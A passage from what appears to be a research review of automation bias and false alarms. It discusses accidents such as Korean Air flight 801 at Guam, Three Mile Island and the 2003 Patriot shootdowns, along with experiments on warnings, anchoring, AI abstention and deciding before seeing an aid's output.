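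In one of the few direct comparisons, a mine-detection experiment by Knocton and colleagues, people who knew the false-alarm rate were less inclined than those who didn't to report more mines when the system raised more alarms. The phishing study by Chen and colleagues also compared telling people about a system's reliability with letting them learn it from experience. Neither study followed people through months of false alarms, the situation that matters most for the cry-wolf effect.

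There is a good argument for telling operators how often a very poor alarm is right. If one alarm in ten is true, about 35% of operators will get ten false alarms in a row at the start (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Some of them will reasonably conclude that the alarm never means anything. A notice that one in ten is real would make these operators take it more seriously, so a warning meant to make users of a good aid more doubtful could have the opposite effect on users of a bad alarm. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would still do so after 200 false alarms.

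Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports related research by Jared LeClerc and a colleague, in which people were more likely to trust and follow advice about snowstorms and icy roads when it came with a probability. However, a forecast probability applies to one storm, like the likelihood that some alarms display, whereas a false-alarm rate describes all of an alarm's signals together.

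Even when people are told how often an alarm is true, other factors may affect their confidence in it. In *Spatial Proximity Of Multiple Alarms And The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, 30 students judged alarms whose probability of being true they knew. Their confidence still depended on how many other alarms were active and how close together they were. This can be reasonable, because alarms from two smoke detectors in one corridor are stronger evidence of a fire than alarms from two at opposite ends of a building. But it is a mistake when all the alarms share a faulty sensor, and operators can't tell that from a separate rate for each alarm.

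## What happened in accidents where the fault was known beforehand?

Accident investigators try to establish who knew about a fault and what they did about it. Their reports cover conditions that experiments rarely reproduce, such as a risk of death, exhaustion after midnight, a senior colleague whom nobody wants to contradict, and a fault that staff have lived with for weeks. Three well-known cases are a Korean airliner at Guam in 1997, the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in 1979 and American Patriot missile batteries in 2003. In each, somebody knew beforehand that an instrument or automated system was unreliable, though not always the person who had to act on it.

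### An airliner and a missing radio beam

Early on 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit Nimitz Hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The fullest account is *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

An instrument landing system guides pilots with two radio beams. The *localizer* shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and the *glideslope* shows whether it is above or below the correct descent path. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FAA took Guam's glideslope out of service on 7 July to rebuild its equipment shelter and cabling, but the localizer still worked. The same day, the FAA issued a notice to pilots that the glideslope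 would be off until 12 September.

Without a glideslope, pilots descend in steps printed on a chart. At Guam, the minimum altitude was 2,000 feet until a point called the outer marker, 1,440 feet until a radio beacon on Nimitz Hill, and 560 feet until the pilots could see the runway. They measured their progress by their distance from the beacon, which stood 3.3 nautical miles before the airport, so the distance fell almost to zero and then rose again.

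The crew had heard about the outage several times. About half an hour before the crash, the captain told the first officer and the flight engineer in his briefing that the glideslope was out. The recorded airport information also mentioned the outage, and the first officer confirmed to the controller that the crew had the recording. Less than three minutes before the crash, the controller cleared the flight for the approach and said the glideslope was unusable. The first officer repeated the clearance but left out the glideslope.

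### What the crew said about it

Eleven seconds after the controller's message, the flight engineer asked whether the glideslope was working, and the captain replied, "yes, yes, it's working." Someone suggested checking, and someone asked, "why is it working?" The first officer said that it was "not useable". The exchange took about five seconds.

About 20 seconds later, someone said the glideslope was incorrect. The captain seemed to agree, saying that its condition was not good that day and they needed to maintain 1,440 feet. But 40 seconds before the crash, he asked again, "isn't glideslope working?" The investigators found no sign that either of the others answered.

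In *Cockpit Voice Recorder Transcript*, NTSB specialist Reitan cautions that transcription "is not a precise science" and that parts of a transcript can mislead out of context. The investigators could not identify some of the voices, and the recording does not show what anyone was looking at. The captain's "yes" could mean he believed the beam was back in service, or only that the needle on his instrument was moving.

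It is also unclear whether he followed the glideslope. He had the first officer set successive altitudes for the autopilot, as a pilot would when descending in steps, but he ordered each new altitude too early. He replaced 2,000 feet with 1,440 while the aircraft was still at about 2,400 feet, and replaced 1,440 with 560 before the aircraft had levelled off, so it descended through both limits without stopping. The aircraft passed below 2,000 feet 1.9 nautical miles before the outer marker and was below 1,440 feet before it reached the marker. It hit the hill at about 660 feet.

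According to the NTSB, the captain may have lost track of his position because he expected to see the runway at any moment, believed he was receiving a valid glideslope signal, or thought the aircraft was closer to the airport than it was. The board concluded that he lost track partly because he was confused about the glideslope and preoccupied with it, failed to check his position against his altitude, and kept expecting a visual approach.

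The dead instrument may therefore have done most of its harm by distracting the crew. In Zhang and colleagues' study, useless advice only slightly slowed students who were judging shapes, but the Korean crew had to keep track of distance and altitude while they wondered about the glideslope. Counting commission errors would miss this harm, because a faulty output can distract operators who never follow it.

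### How a dead beam can produce a reading

A glideslope transmitter sends two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. The needle in the cockpit shows the difference in their strength, so it sits in the centre when the tones are equally strong. A warning flag covers the needle unless the receiver detects enough of both tones. When the transmitter is off, the receiver keeps searching the empty channel and may pick up other signals. Even voices and music contain the two tones. If a stray signal contains both at similar strength, the needle moves to the centre and the flag disappears, as they would on a perfect descent.

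An FAA engineer testified that such brief appearances and disappearances of the flag, which pilots call "flag pops", are fairly common in test flights with the transmitter off. He inferred from the crew's remarks that the flag must have been out of sight at times. Korean Air and the Korean aviation authority had already tested a Boeing 747 on the ground and found that a stray signal could both centre the needle and remove the flag.

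The NTSB accepted that stray signals might have moved the captain's needle but doubted that they could have kept it steady and the flag hidden over several miles. The ground tests used an extreme signal sent from very near the aircraft's antenna. The captain's display also had horizontal and vertical steering bars, which would have moved much as they do with a working glideslope, although they were responding to the descent rate he had selected. He may have mistaken their movement for glideslope guidance. A separate indicator would not have shown that the autopilot had captured a glideslope signal, and the board thought that this and the flag should have been enough to show that the glideslope was not working.

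The NTSB considered it unreasonable to rely on any glideslope signal after an official report that the beam was unusable. It asked the FAA to tell pilots to disregard an indication from such a transmitter "regardless of its apparent validity". This warning is unusually useful because it covers the case where the instrument appears to be working. A pilot who knows only that the glideslope is out may expect a motionless needle and a warning flag, and may take a moving needle as evidence that the glideslope has been repaired.

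### When the notice may be wrong

That inference has some basis, because notices about equipment can also be wrong. After the accident, investigators interviewed Steve Thornton, a captain who trained and checked other pilots at the airline Ryan International. According to the NTSB's *Interview Summaries*, he complained that the glideslope on the nearby island of Saipan was usable but had been officially out of service for months. Guam's glideslope returned to service on 31 August, twelve days before the date in the notice.

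A pilot could believe such a notice, know that most notices are right, and still have reason to doubt it after looking at the instrument. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of notices are out of date, that a working beam always gives a steady needle without a flag, and that a dead beam does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pilot who sees a steady needle and no flag should put the probability that the beam is working at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%.

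The controller's message should have removed most of this doubt. If a controller who calls the beam unusable is wrong only once in 1,000 times, the probability that the beam is working, given the same display, is 9%. Ignoring a working glideslope would only have given the crew some extra work with the chart, while relying on a faulty one could have killed everyone on board. The right procedure was to descend in steps whether or not the beam was working, so the crew did not need to decide if it was.

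### Fatigue, training and unanswered alarms

The board did not mention the glideslope in its statement of probable cause. In its *Findings*, it attributed the accident to the captain's inadequate briefing and execution of the approach and to the other two officers' failure to monitor and cross-check him. It listed his fatigue, Korean Air's training and the FAA's handling of a ground-based alarm as contributing factors.

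The captain had said "really... sleepy" about 20 minutes before the crash. It was after midnight in Seoul, past his usual bedtime, and he had been awake for 11 hours since a nap. The board thought his fixation on the glideslope at the expense of other information was typical of fatigue. If so, a better-worded notice might not have helped him much, since he had understood this one well enough to repeat it in his briefing.

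Korean Air's training may explain the confusion about distance. The simulator sessions repeatedly used the same approach without a glideslope, to a Seoul airport where the distance equipment was at the airport. No session included an approach like Guam's, in which pilots count down the distance to a beacon and then fly past it. A pilot who assumed that his display showed the distance to the airport would have thought he was more than three miles closer to the airport than he was. The captain had also landed at Guam on 4 July, with a working glideslope and good visibility, three days before the outage began.

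The captain left the step-down points and their altitudes out of his briefing, which made it harder for the other two officers to notice that he was descending too early. Investigators found an out-of-date chart in the cockpit, so the first officer may also have been checking the captain's descent against the wrong altitudes. But the board could not tell whether the two officers had missed the captain's mistakes or had been reluctant to challenge him.

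The crew also received true alarms. The aircraft's ground proximity warning system, which measures height above the terrain, called out "five hundred" 26 seconds before the crash, and the flight engineer said "eh?" in astonishment. Twelve seconds before the crash, it called out "minimums", and three seconds later it gave an alert for descending too fast. The first officer answered, "sink rate okay," although the aircraft was descending too fast, at 1,400 feet per minute. Six seconds before impact, he called for the crew to abandon the landing. The board calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb at the "minimums" call.

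The crew debated an instrument that could give them no information and failed to act promptly on the ground proximity alerts, which were correct. They needed to trust those alerts while doubting the other instrument, and a stronger warning about automation in general might have made them even less willing to believe the alerts.

### The altitude alarm that the FAA inhibited

Controllers had an alarm that could have revealed the early descent. The *minimum safe altitude warning system* compares an aircraft's height on radar with the lowest safe height for its position, and sounds when the aircraft is too low or soon will be. It is an alarm in the sense used here, despite its name.

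Controllers at Guam considered many of the system's alarms false, so the FAA's technicians developed software that suppressed every alarm within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The software went into use in February 1995. Because the system covered a radius of only 55 miles, the alarm remained active only in a ring one mile wide. The FAA had switched it off in about 96% of the coverage area, including every approach to the airport.

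FAA representatives told the NTSB that inhibiting the alarm was a temporary way to reduce nuisance alarms, but the FAA could not document its specific reasons. Its inspectors recorded the change in July 1995 as an "informational" item, which required no action, and their April 1997 report did not mention it. The 1995 report referred to a notice to pilots about the inhibited alarm, but neither the investigators nor the FAA could find one, and the FAA said it would not normally issue one. Pilots were officially notified that the glideslope was unavailable, but probably not that the alarm was inhibited too.

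When the board simulated the flight with the original settings, the alarm sounded 64 seconds before the crash, with the aircraft at 1,700 feet. The approach controller would have had to call the airport tower, which would then have had to call the crew. The board concluded that there would have been enough time. That seems likely, but it depends on both controllers acting promptly and the crew responding faster than they did to the cockpit alerts. The approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over, against his instructions. A second radar system displayed a visual alert six seconds before the crash, too late to help.

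After the FAA restored the system with adjusted settings 17 days after the accident, controllers received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or roughly 6,600 a year, perhaps without a single aircraft in danger. Controllers exposed to so many false alarms might well show the cry-wolf effect. But a controller who hears a doubtful alarm can look at the radar for a few seconds and still catch the rare true one. Suppressing the alarm removed that possibility for every flight. In effect, an organisation discounted every alarm, and the suppression lasted two and a half years because nobody treated it as a fault that needed repair.

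### Pilots who landed without the glideslope

Many other crews flew to Guam during the outage. Steve Qetzell, a Continental first officer, was flying a Boeing 747 that landed there earlier the same night. He told the NTSB that the glideslope was "flagged off" but the localizer was steady. He also said he would treat a glideslope described as unreliable as if it were out of service. His captain had not tuned in the landing system. They turned towards the runway inside the Nimitz Hill beacon, in clear air and with the airport in sight.

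Kevin Clancy, another Continental captain, had seen a false indication the afternoon before the crash, while testing new navigation equipment on a Boeing 727. His glideslope needle was centred and no flag was showing. The autopilot would not connect to the signal when he tried it, although another display indicated that it had captured the beam. He then flew above the correct path, and the needle stayed centred when a working glideslope would have shown that he was too high.

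Clancy landed safely despite a more convincing false reading than the one the NTSB thought likely on the Korean aircraft. His first officer told the NTSB that they "never thought twice" about it because they knew the glideslope was out. The warning worked as intended, but they were flying in daylight with good visibility and could test the needle without depending on it. The captain of flight 801 was tired, rain hid the airport from his crew, and they were busy with an approach they had not practised. The two readings may also have had different causes, because mechanics later traced display faults on Clancy's aircraft to the new equipment.

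### Three Mile Island: a true reading that looked familiar

Unlike at Guam, where a faulty instrument received too much attention, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania gave too little weight to a correct reading because a known fault seemed to explain it. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and much of the reactor's fuel melted.

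The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that when a control room light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, though it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The temperature in the drain pipe beyond the valve was a better clue, because escaping steam and water heat the pipe. Under one plant procedure, 200 degrees Fahrenheit indicated an open valve. Another required operators to shut a backup valve, the *block valve*, at 130 degrees.

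Operators testified that the pipe was normally hot because the relief valve or another valve nearby had been leaking slightly. One had found earlier readings of about 198 degrees in the plant's logs. The shift supervisor remembered seeing temperatures of around 230 degrees on the morning of the accident, and the recorded data reached 285. He and a colleague dismissed the high temperatures. As a second reason for doing so, the supervisor said he knew the valve had opened briefly and expected the pipe to stay hot for a while.

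The known leak therefore helped the operators explain away a true reading, though it was not their only explanation. They had good reason not to treat a reading above the 130-degree limit as a sign of a new problem, because the pipe exceeded that limit every day. But a leak that usually produced about 200 degrees was a poorer explanation for 285. To discount the sensor correctly, they needed to compare the reading with its usual level and watch whether it fell as the pipe cooled. Instead, they seem to have treated all high readings as the same familiar condition, regardless of how high they were.

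The plant's managers had made the high temperatures easier to ignore by leaving the fault in place, because staff get used to ignoring an instrument that shows the same fault every day. Under the managers' own procedure, someone should already have closed the block valve after weeks of high temperatures. That would have stopped the loss of water when the relief valve stuck open.

Other conditions in the control room made true signals hard to pick out. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. Tags on the panel marked equipment that was out of service, and operators testified that a tag for a different piece of equipment covered an indicator light for a valve in the emergency water supply.

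The operators' training had emphasised the danger of overfilling the cooling system. When they saw a high water level in part of it, they believed that the system held too much water and reduced the emergency flow. That belief gave them another reason to think that nothing was leaking badly, so the accident should not be blamed mainly on the hot pipe.

### The Patriot shootdowns: who had heard about the fault?

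During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, ground-based Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. In April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Defense Department, published a summary of its review. The panel found that the electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly had performed very poorly. This did not surprise the panel, because many training exercises had shown the same weakness, but it was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. It also found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

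The British Ministry of Defence reached a similar conclusion about training in its 2004 summary of the Tornado inquiry. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than identifying false alarms.

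The official summaries therefore show that exercises had revealed an identification problem and that crews had learned to trust the system. They do not describe any warning to crews that the system might mistake an aircraft for a missile. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, writes that tests before the war had already revealed such misclassifications, and that neither software changes nor training had dealt with them adequately. His commentary is informed, but it doesn't show what any particular crew had heard about the problem.

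If the crew had no specific warning, their decision shows that an organisation can know about a fault without telling the people who need to act on it, but it isn't evidence that warnings fail. A useful warning could have included how rare enemy missiles were. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine enemy ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken only one friendly flight in 1,000 for an enemy ballistic missile, it would have made 41 false identifications and at most nine true ones, so at most 18% of its missile identifications would have been correct.

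Even with that figure, a crew that believed a missile was about to kill them might have fired, because waiting would have seemed more dangerous. To make waiting reasonable, the Army would have had to warn them about false identifications and also give them better identification equipment, a fuller picture of the air traffic or a way to confirm the threat with another unit.

### Why accident reports exaggerate the failure of warnings

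Investigators write long reports about crews who crash and almost nothing about crews who ignore a failed instrument and land safely. Because of this *selection effect*, reports of accidents in which people knew of a fault can make that knowledge seem to do little good, even if it nearly always prevents harm.

Suppose crews make a million approaches with a glideslope that isn't working. Crews notified of the fault crash once in 100,000 approaches and crews not notified crash once in 1,000, so a notice prevents 99% of crashes. If crews get a notice before 999,000 of the approaches, about ten of those end in a crash, and the remaining 1,000 approaches produce one more. An investigator who studied all eleven crashes would find that ten of the crews had known about the fault, and might conclude that notices are useless.

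The outage at Guam shows how cases where crews correctly ignore a false reading can go unrecorded. The NTSB found no pilot reports about the landing system in the facility's maintenance log from 7 July to 6 August. Clancy had seen a false glideslope during that period, but he suspected a fault in his aircraft, did not enter it in the aircraft's maintenance log and only discussed it with his chief pilot. Without the accident the next night, there might be no public record that a crew had seen a convincing false reading and ignored it.

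Investigators also know how the flight ended, which makes a notice about the glideslope stand out as the crucial piece of information. The crew had to deal with that notice along with the weather, the flight plan, the radio frequencies and the landing checklist. Several things went wrong in every accident described here, so nobody can tell from a single case whether the operators would have done better or worse without knowing about the fault.

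Accidents are much better evidence about how a warning can fail than about how often it does. In the Guam recording, the captain announces a fault and then wonders aloud half an hour later whether it exists. One clear case shows that this can happen to trained professionals with their own lives at stake. The operators' testimony from Three Mile Island shows that a known fault can also make a true reading seem unimportant.

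To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to study every flight that encountered the fault. Wickens and colleagues did something similar when they used radar tracks to study controllers' responses to conflict alerts. For a glideslope outage, researchers could compare approaches before, during and after the repair, in similar weather, and count how many aircraft went below the permitted altitudes. The data would then include crews who descended correctly, whether or not they reported the landing.

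## Why can people believe a warning and still follow the output, and what helps?

The captain of flight 801 told his crew that the glideslope was out of service, and half an hour later he asked whether it was working. Exhaustion and a moving needle may explain his lapse, but rested students in laboratories also follow outputs they know may be wrong. An employer choosing a remedy needs to know what goes wrong between an operator hearing the warning and making the decision.

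### Looking without taking it in

Manzey and colleagues (2012) distinguished three ways people follow a wrong output. Some leave some of the evidence against it unchecked. Others see that the evidence contradicts the aid but follow the aid anyway. Still others look at the evidence without taking it in, like someone who glances at a watch and a moment later can't say what time it is.

The Berlin spacecraft simulation logged every reading a student opened, so the researchers could tell who had looked. The table covers the missed-fault experiment that Bahner and colleagues published in 2008 and the two experiments from 2012. All the students had heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

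| Experiment | Followed the false diagnosis | Had not opened every reading needed to refute it | Had opened them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 17 of 23 | 13 or 14 | 3 or 4 |
| 2012, first | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| 2012, second | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis in the 2008 experiment had opened all the information they needed to refute it, compared with about three fifths in the first 2012 experiment. Across all three experiments, 19 or 20 of the 46 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all of that information.

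A reminder to check could have helped only the students who had skipped a reading, which was most of them in the 2008 experiment. In the first 2012 experiment, a reminder could have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors. It would probably have prevented fewer, because students who caught the false diagnosis had not opened significantly more of the necessary readings than students who followed it.

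Students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. This doesn't show that looking longer would have helped the others, since the successful students may have slowed down because they had already noticed that something was wrong.

In the second 2012 experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five students who had opened all the readings and still followed the aid, four could not report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

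The three students may have misread the nitrogen flow, or they may have later filled in their memory of it from the diagnosis, as some pilots apparently did with the engine fire that never happened. Either way, they had not noticed that the flow contradicted the diagnosis. The readings were clear enough for 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid in the first experiment to diagnose the same fault correctly.

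Only one of the 11 students knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly say why. The evidence in Berlin was clear, and people may knowingly overrule evidence more often when it is ambiguous. In those cases, a warning can state which source takes priority, like the one about out-of-service glideslopes that the NTSB proposed after Guam.

Inattentive checking is harder to fix. An operator could write down each value, or say what it should be before opening it, to make a mismatch harder to overlook. The Berlin researchers tested neither idea.

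*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of automation bias. In "weak" automation bias, people follow an output without consulting easily available contrary evidence, which the paper associates with negligence. In "strong" automation bias, people know about the contrary evidence but still defer to the machine. The four Berlin students who looked without taking anything in don't fit either description well. A supervisor who searched the log for skipped checks would find that they had made all the required ones.

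### Why discredited information keeps its influence

People can also be influenced by information they know is worthless. Psychologists have studied this mostly without automation, so the results only partly apply to operators.

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just considered. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked students at the University of Virginia how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most of the students first received a high number, supposedly an ID number, and judged whether the phone book listed more or fewer physicians than that. The analysis covered 408 students who had said they knew little about the subject.

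Students who had not seen an ID number estimated 219 physicians on average. Before the comparison, three other groups read a warning that large numbers in people's heads push their estimates up, and that they should avoid this. They still averaged 487, 501 and 539. Another group averaged 745 before reading the warning. When they had a chance to revise afterward, they lowered their estimates, but not by enough.

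If unwarned students would typically have answered 745, seeing the number raised estimates by 526, and the warnings removed between two fifths and half of that increase. This calculation is rough, because the groups that had seen the number did not differ significantly from one another. But it suggests that the warnings may have reduced the number's effect a fair amount, even though every warned group's estimates remained well above 219.

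The students thought the warning applied mainly to other people. They rated others as more susceptible than themselves and rated the number's influence on their own answers close to "no effect". But those who reported no effect at all gave an average estimate of 365, two thirds higher than the average for students who had not seen the number. Someone who believes that automation misleads people but feels unaffected has no reason to change an answer.

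Unlike an ID number, an aid's output usually contains some information, so letting it influence a decision is often right. The phone-book experiment most resembles cases like Guam, where the dead glideslope gave the crew no information about their height. Wilson and colleagues also found that an arbitrary number did not influence people who knew the subject. Anchoring is therefore likely to matter most when an operator must estimate a quantity, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, from little evidence, and less when a controller can see both aircraft on the radar.

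Information can also keep influencing people after it has been withdrawn. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, had 125 students read a series of messages about a minibus accident. An early message said that the passengers were elderly. For four of the five groups, a later message said that they were not. About 15 minutes after reading, the students answered questions such as why it was hard to get the passengers out of the bus.

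A retraction alone did not significantly reduce references to elderly passengers. Adding a general warning that reporters do not always check facts before releasing them made no difference. A more specific warning explained, with examples, how people keep using retracted information. On the questions that produced most of the references, it reduced them by 53 to 63% compared with students who had read no retraction. Telling students that the passengers were really college hockey players reduced them by 42 to 67%. In a further experiment, combining the specific warning with a replacement explanation worked better than either alone, but the retracted information still had some influence.

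The specific warning did not make students write less or remember fewer correct facts, so they were discounting selectively. This is encouraging, but they could do so because the retraction had identified exactly which statement was false. An operator given a general warning about an aid does not know which of its outputs are wrong.

The usual explanation is that people build a mental account of an event and would rather keep a discredited part than leave a gap. A notice can fill the gap by telling operators what to use instead, for example by adding "so descend by the altitudes on the chart" to "the glideslope is out." This explanation applies most closely to automation when someone has already absorbed a chatbot's false claim and then sees a correction. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* reports that correcting false information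 afterwards generally worked better than warning people beforehand, though both helped. But someone has to find the error before it can be corrected, and by then the operator may have acted on it.

### What it takes to correct one's own judgement

Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out in 1994 what people need to correct a biased judgement. In Wilson and colleagues' summary, people must know that their judgement is biased, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the bias, and be able to make the correction.

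A notice that an aid can be wrong meets few of these conditions. Operators can't learn from it that their own judgement has shifted, and they can't learn from an error rate how far it has shifted. A judge who reads that a risk score has limited accuracy still can't work out whether seeing the score raised his estimate by two percentage points or by twenty. The direction of the shift is easier to know with automation than with most biases, because it is normally towards the output.

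People who don't know the size of a bias can correct too little or too much. The students with the phone book corrected too little. In the Wisconsin warnings experiment, people who got graphical warnings, feedback and rewards followed the machine less often when it was closer to the truth, so they corrected in the wrong places. Studies of forewarning from before 1994 were no more consistent. A blog post, *Overcoming Bias*, quotes Wilson and Brekke as finding "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" in them.

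An operator with a reliable second source, such as an accurate gauge, can use it and doesn't have to estimate how much the aid has influenced them. Operators therefore benefit more from independent evidence, or from not seeing a bad output at all, than from trying to correct for its influence afterwards.

### Too much work, too little time, nothing to check against

Operators who pay attention and want to be accurate may still lack a practical way to check. Even in Berlin, where checking took a few clicks, students skipped more of the necessary steps when checking became more complicated. In the first 2012 experiment, they completed 98% of the steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to distinguish between two possible faults. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair once they approved it left out these interventions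 most often.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The same comparison is a useful test for any remedy that depends on checking. If verifying a chatbot's memo takes a lawyer as long as writing one, the lawyer might as well write it, and a notice to "verify important information" doesn't make verifying any faster.

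Reducing the workload will not prevent every error. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. But when an employer leaves no time for checking, the operator is no longer mainly at fault, and Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. They give the example of Lavender, an Israeli military system that proposed targets. Reports suggest that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target, which is too little time to verify it even with a warning on the screen.

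### Taking the bad output away

If an output is worthless, the simplest remedy is to remove it. A US aviation rule, 14 CFR 91.213, takes this approach to broken equipment. Pilots of many small aircraft may fly with a broken instrument that the flight does not require, but only after someone has removed it, or deactivated it and labelled it "Inoperative". A qualified pilot or mechanic must also decide that it is not a hazard. Larger aircraft generally fly under an approved list of items that may be out of order, with conditions for each.

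A label alone would warn the pilot but leave a needle that might still move. Deactivating the instrument removes the reading, so the pilot can't follow, misread or argue about it. The pilot loses little, because a broken instrument provides no useful information.

The rule would not have solved the problem at Guam, because the broken transmitter was on the ground and the aircraft's receiver was working. The crew could have covered the display or tuned it out for that approach, but would have needed it again at the next airport. Labels can also cause problems, like the tag at Three Mile Island that covered another indicator.

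Nobody seems to have tested this rule against a warning. However, three experiments described earlier compared people given an imperfect aid and a warning with people given no aid. People did better without the aid on the tissue pictures, but better with it on Skitka's flight task and in the Berlin simulation.

Employers should therefore remove an instrument that has stopped working, but removing an aid that only makes mistakes is often wrong. Before switching off such an aid, they should find out how well people do the work without it. Skipping this step can be dangerous, as at Guam, where the altitude alarm could have alerted controllers in time if it had not been switched off.

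### Withholding only the doubtful outputs

A less drastic measure is *abstention*, in which the aid gives no output when it is likely to be wrong. For example, the 90% reliable version of the luggage-screening aid with four messages classed 16 bags in 100 as doubtful, and six of its ten errors were among them. If it gave no output for those bags, only four of the other 84 outputs would be wrong, so about 95% would be correct.

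The screener would then have to judge the 16 bags alone. The aid would have been right about ten of them (63%), so a screener who had been following its advice would gain only by getting more than ten right. That may be difficult, because those images are also harder for people. The four remaining errors would be among the aid's confident outputs, which screeners might check less.

Such a system works only if people still listen to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance. For some, the AI announced that it would advise only when this seemed beneficial, and it withheld advice on two decisions. For the others, it always gave advice. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last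 two decisions, where everyone received one.

| How people rated their own financial expertise | AI always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept later advice. Its effect on them differed from its effect on everyone else (*p* = 0.016), whose small decline in acceptance could easily be chance. When experts had first chosen a poor option, those who had experienced abstention later accepted 67% of the advice, while those whose AI always advised accepted 41%. The two groups had accepted advice about equally often before the first abstention, so abstention seems to have kept the experts from losing interest in the advice.

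Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to people being spared the effort of reconciling each piece of advice with their own opinion. Experts in the abstention group did rate the mental burden lower (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But in the researchers' own analysis, the lower burden accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased.

The AI abstained at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. The experiment therefore shows how people react to an aid that sometimes gives no advice, but not whether abstention protects them from bad advice. No group in the experiment received a warning. An employer would also have to make sure that operators didn't mistake an abstention for an "all clear". The experiment's message, "No advice available", avoided that, but a blank screen might not.

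An aid could instead hedge the doubtful answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without making them more accurate. This is blanket discounting, probably because, as with general warnings, people learned that an answer was doubtful but had no better one.

### Deciding before seeing the output

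If an output acts as an anchor, forming a judgement before seeing it could help an operator. For example, a radiologist would record a finding before opening the AI's. The AI's finding then can't bias the radiologist's first judgement, and any disagreement between the two becomes obvious.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people were less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they were more confident in their own. The analysis covers 206 cases in which 27 people had given an answer and then saw the AI give a different one. The odds that they adopted the AI's answer were 42% lower for each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale. For example, a person with a 50% chance of switching at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance at the next level up.

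This makes people more independent of the AI, but not necessarily more accurate. The analysis controlled for whether the person's first answer and the AI's answer were right, so confidence mattered independently of both. A confident person who was wrong would also have been harder to persuade. In the finance experiment, where everyone made their own decision first, self-rated experts whose AI always gave advice rejected more than 60% of its recommendations, although all of them were sound.

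Considerable over-reliance also remains when people decide on an answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, people answered before seeing the advice. Bo and colleagues used this procedure too, and people without a disclaimer still followed more than half of the wrong advice on the logic questions. Because so much of the evidence comes from people who had already committed to an answer, it may underestimate over-reliance among those who ask a chatbot first.

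The procedure takes roughly as much time as doing the job without the aid, which may defeat the purpose of having one. It can be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but hardly for every turn on a courier's route. It is also impossible when the operator learns of the problem from the output, as with most alarms.

Researchers have not properly compared the effect of warning people with the effect of having them decide before they see the output. The experiment with the Wisconsin warnings had versions with and without this initial decision, but only to test whether the warnings worked better in one of them.

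### Making people stop and think

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people can't accept an output without thinking. One form has people decide before they see the output, and others make them wait or give a reason for accepting it. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

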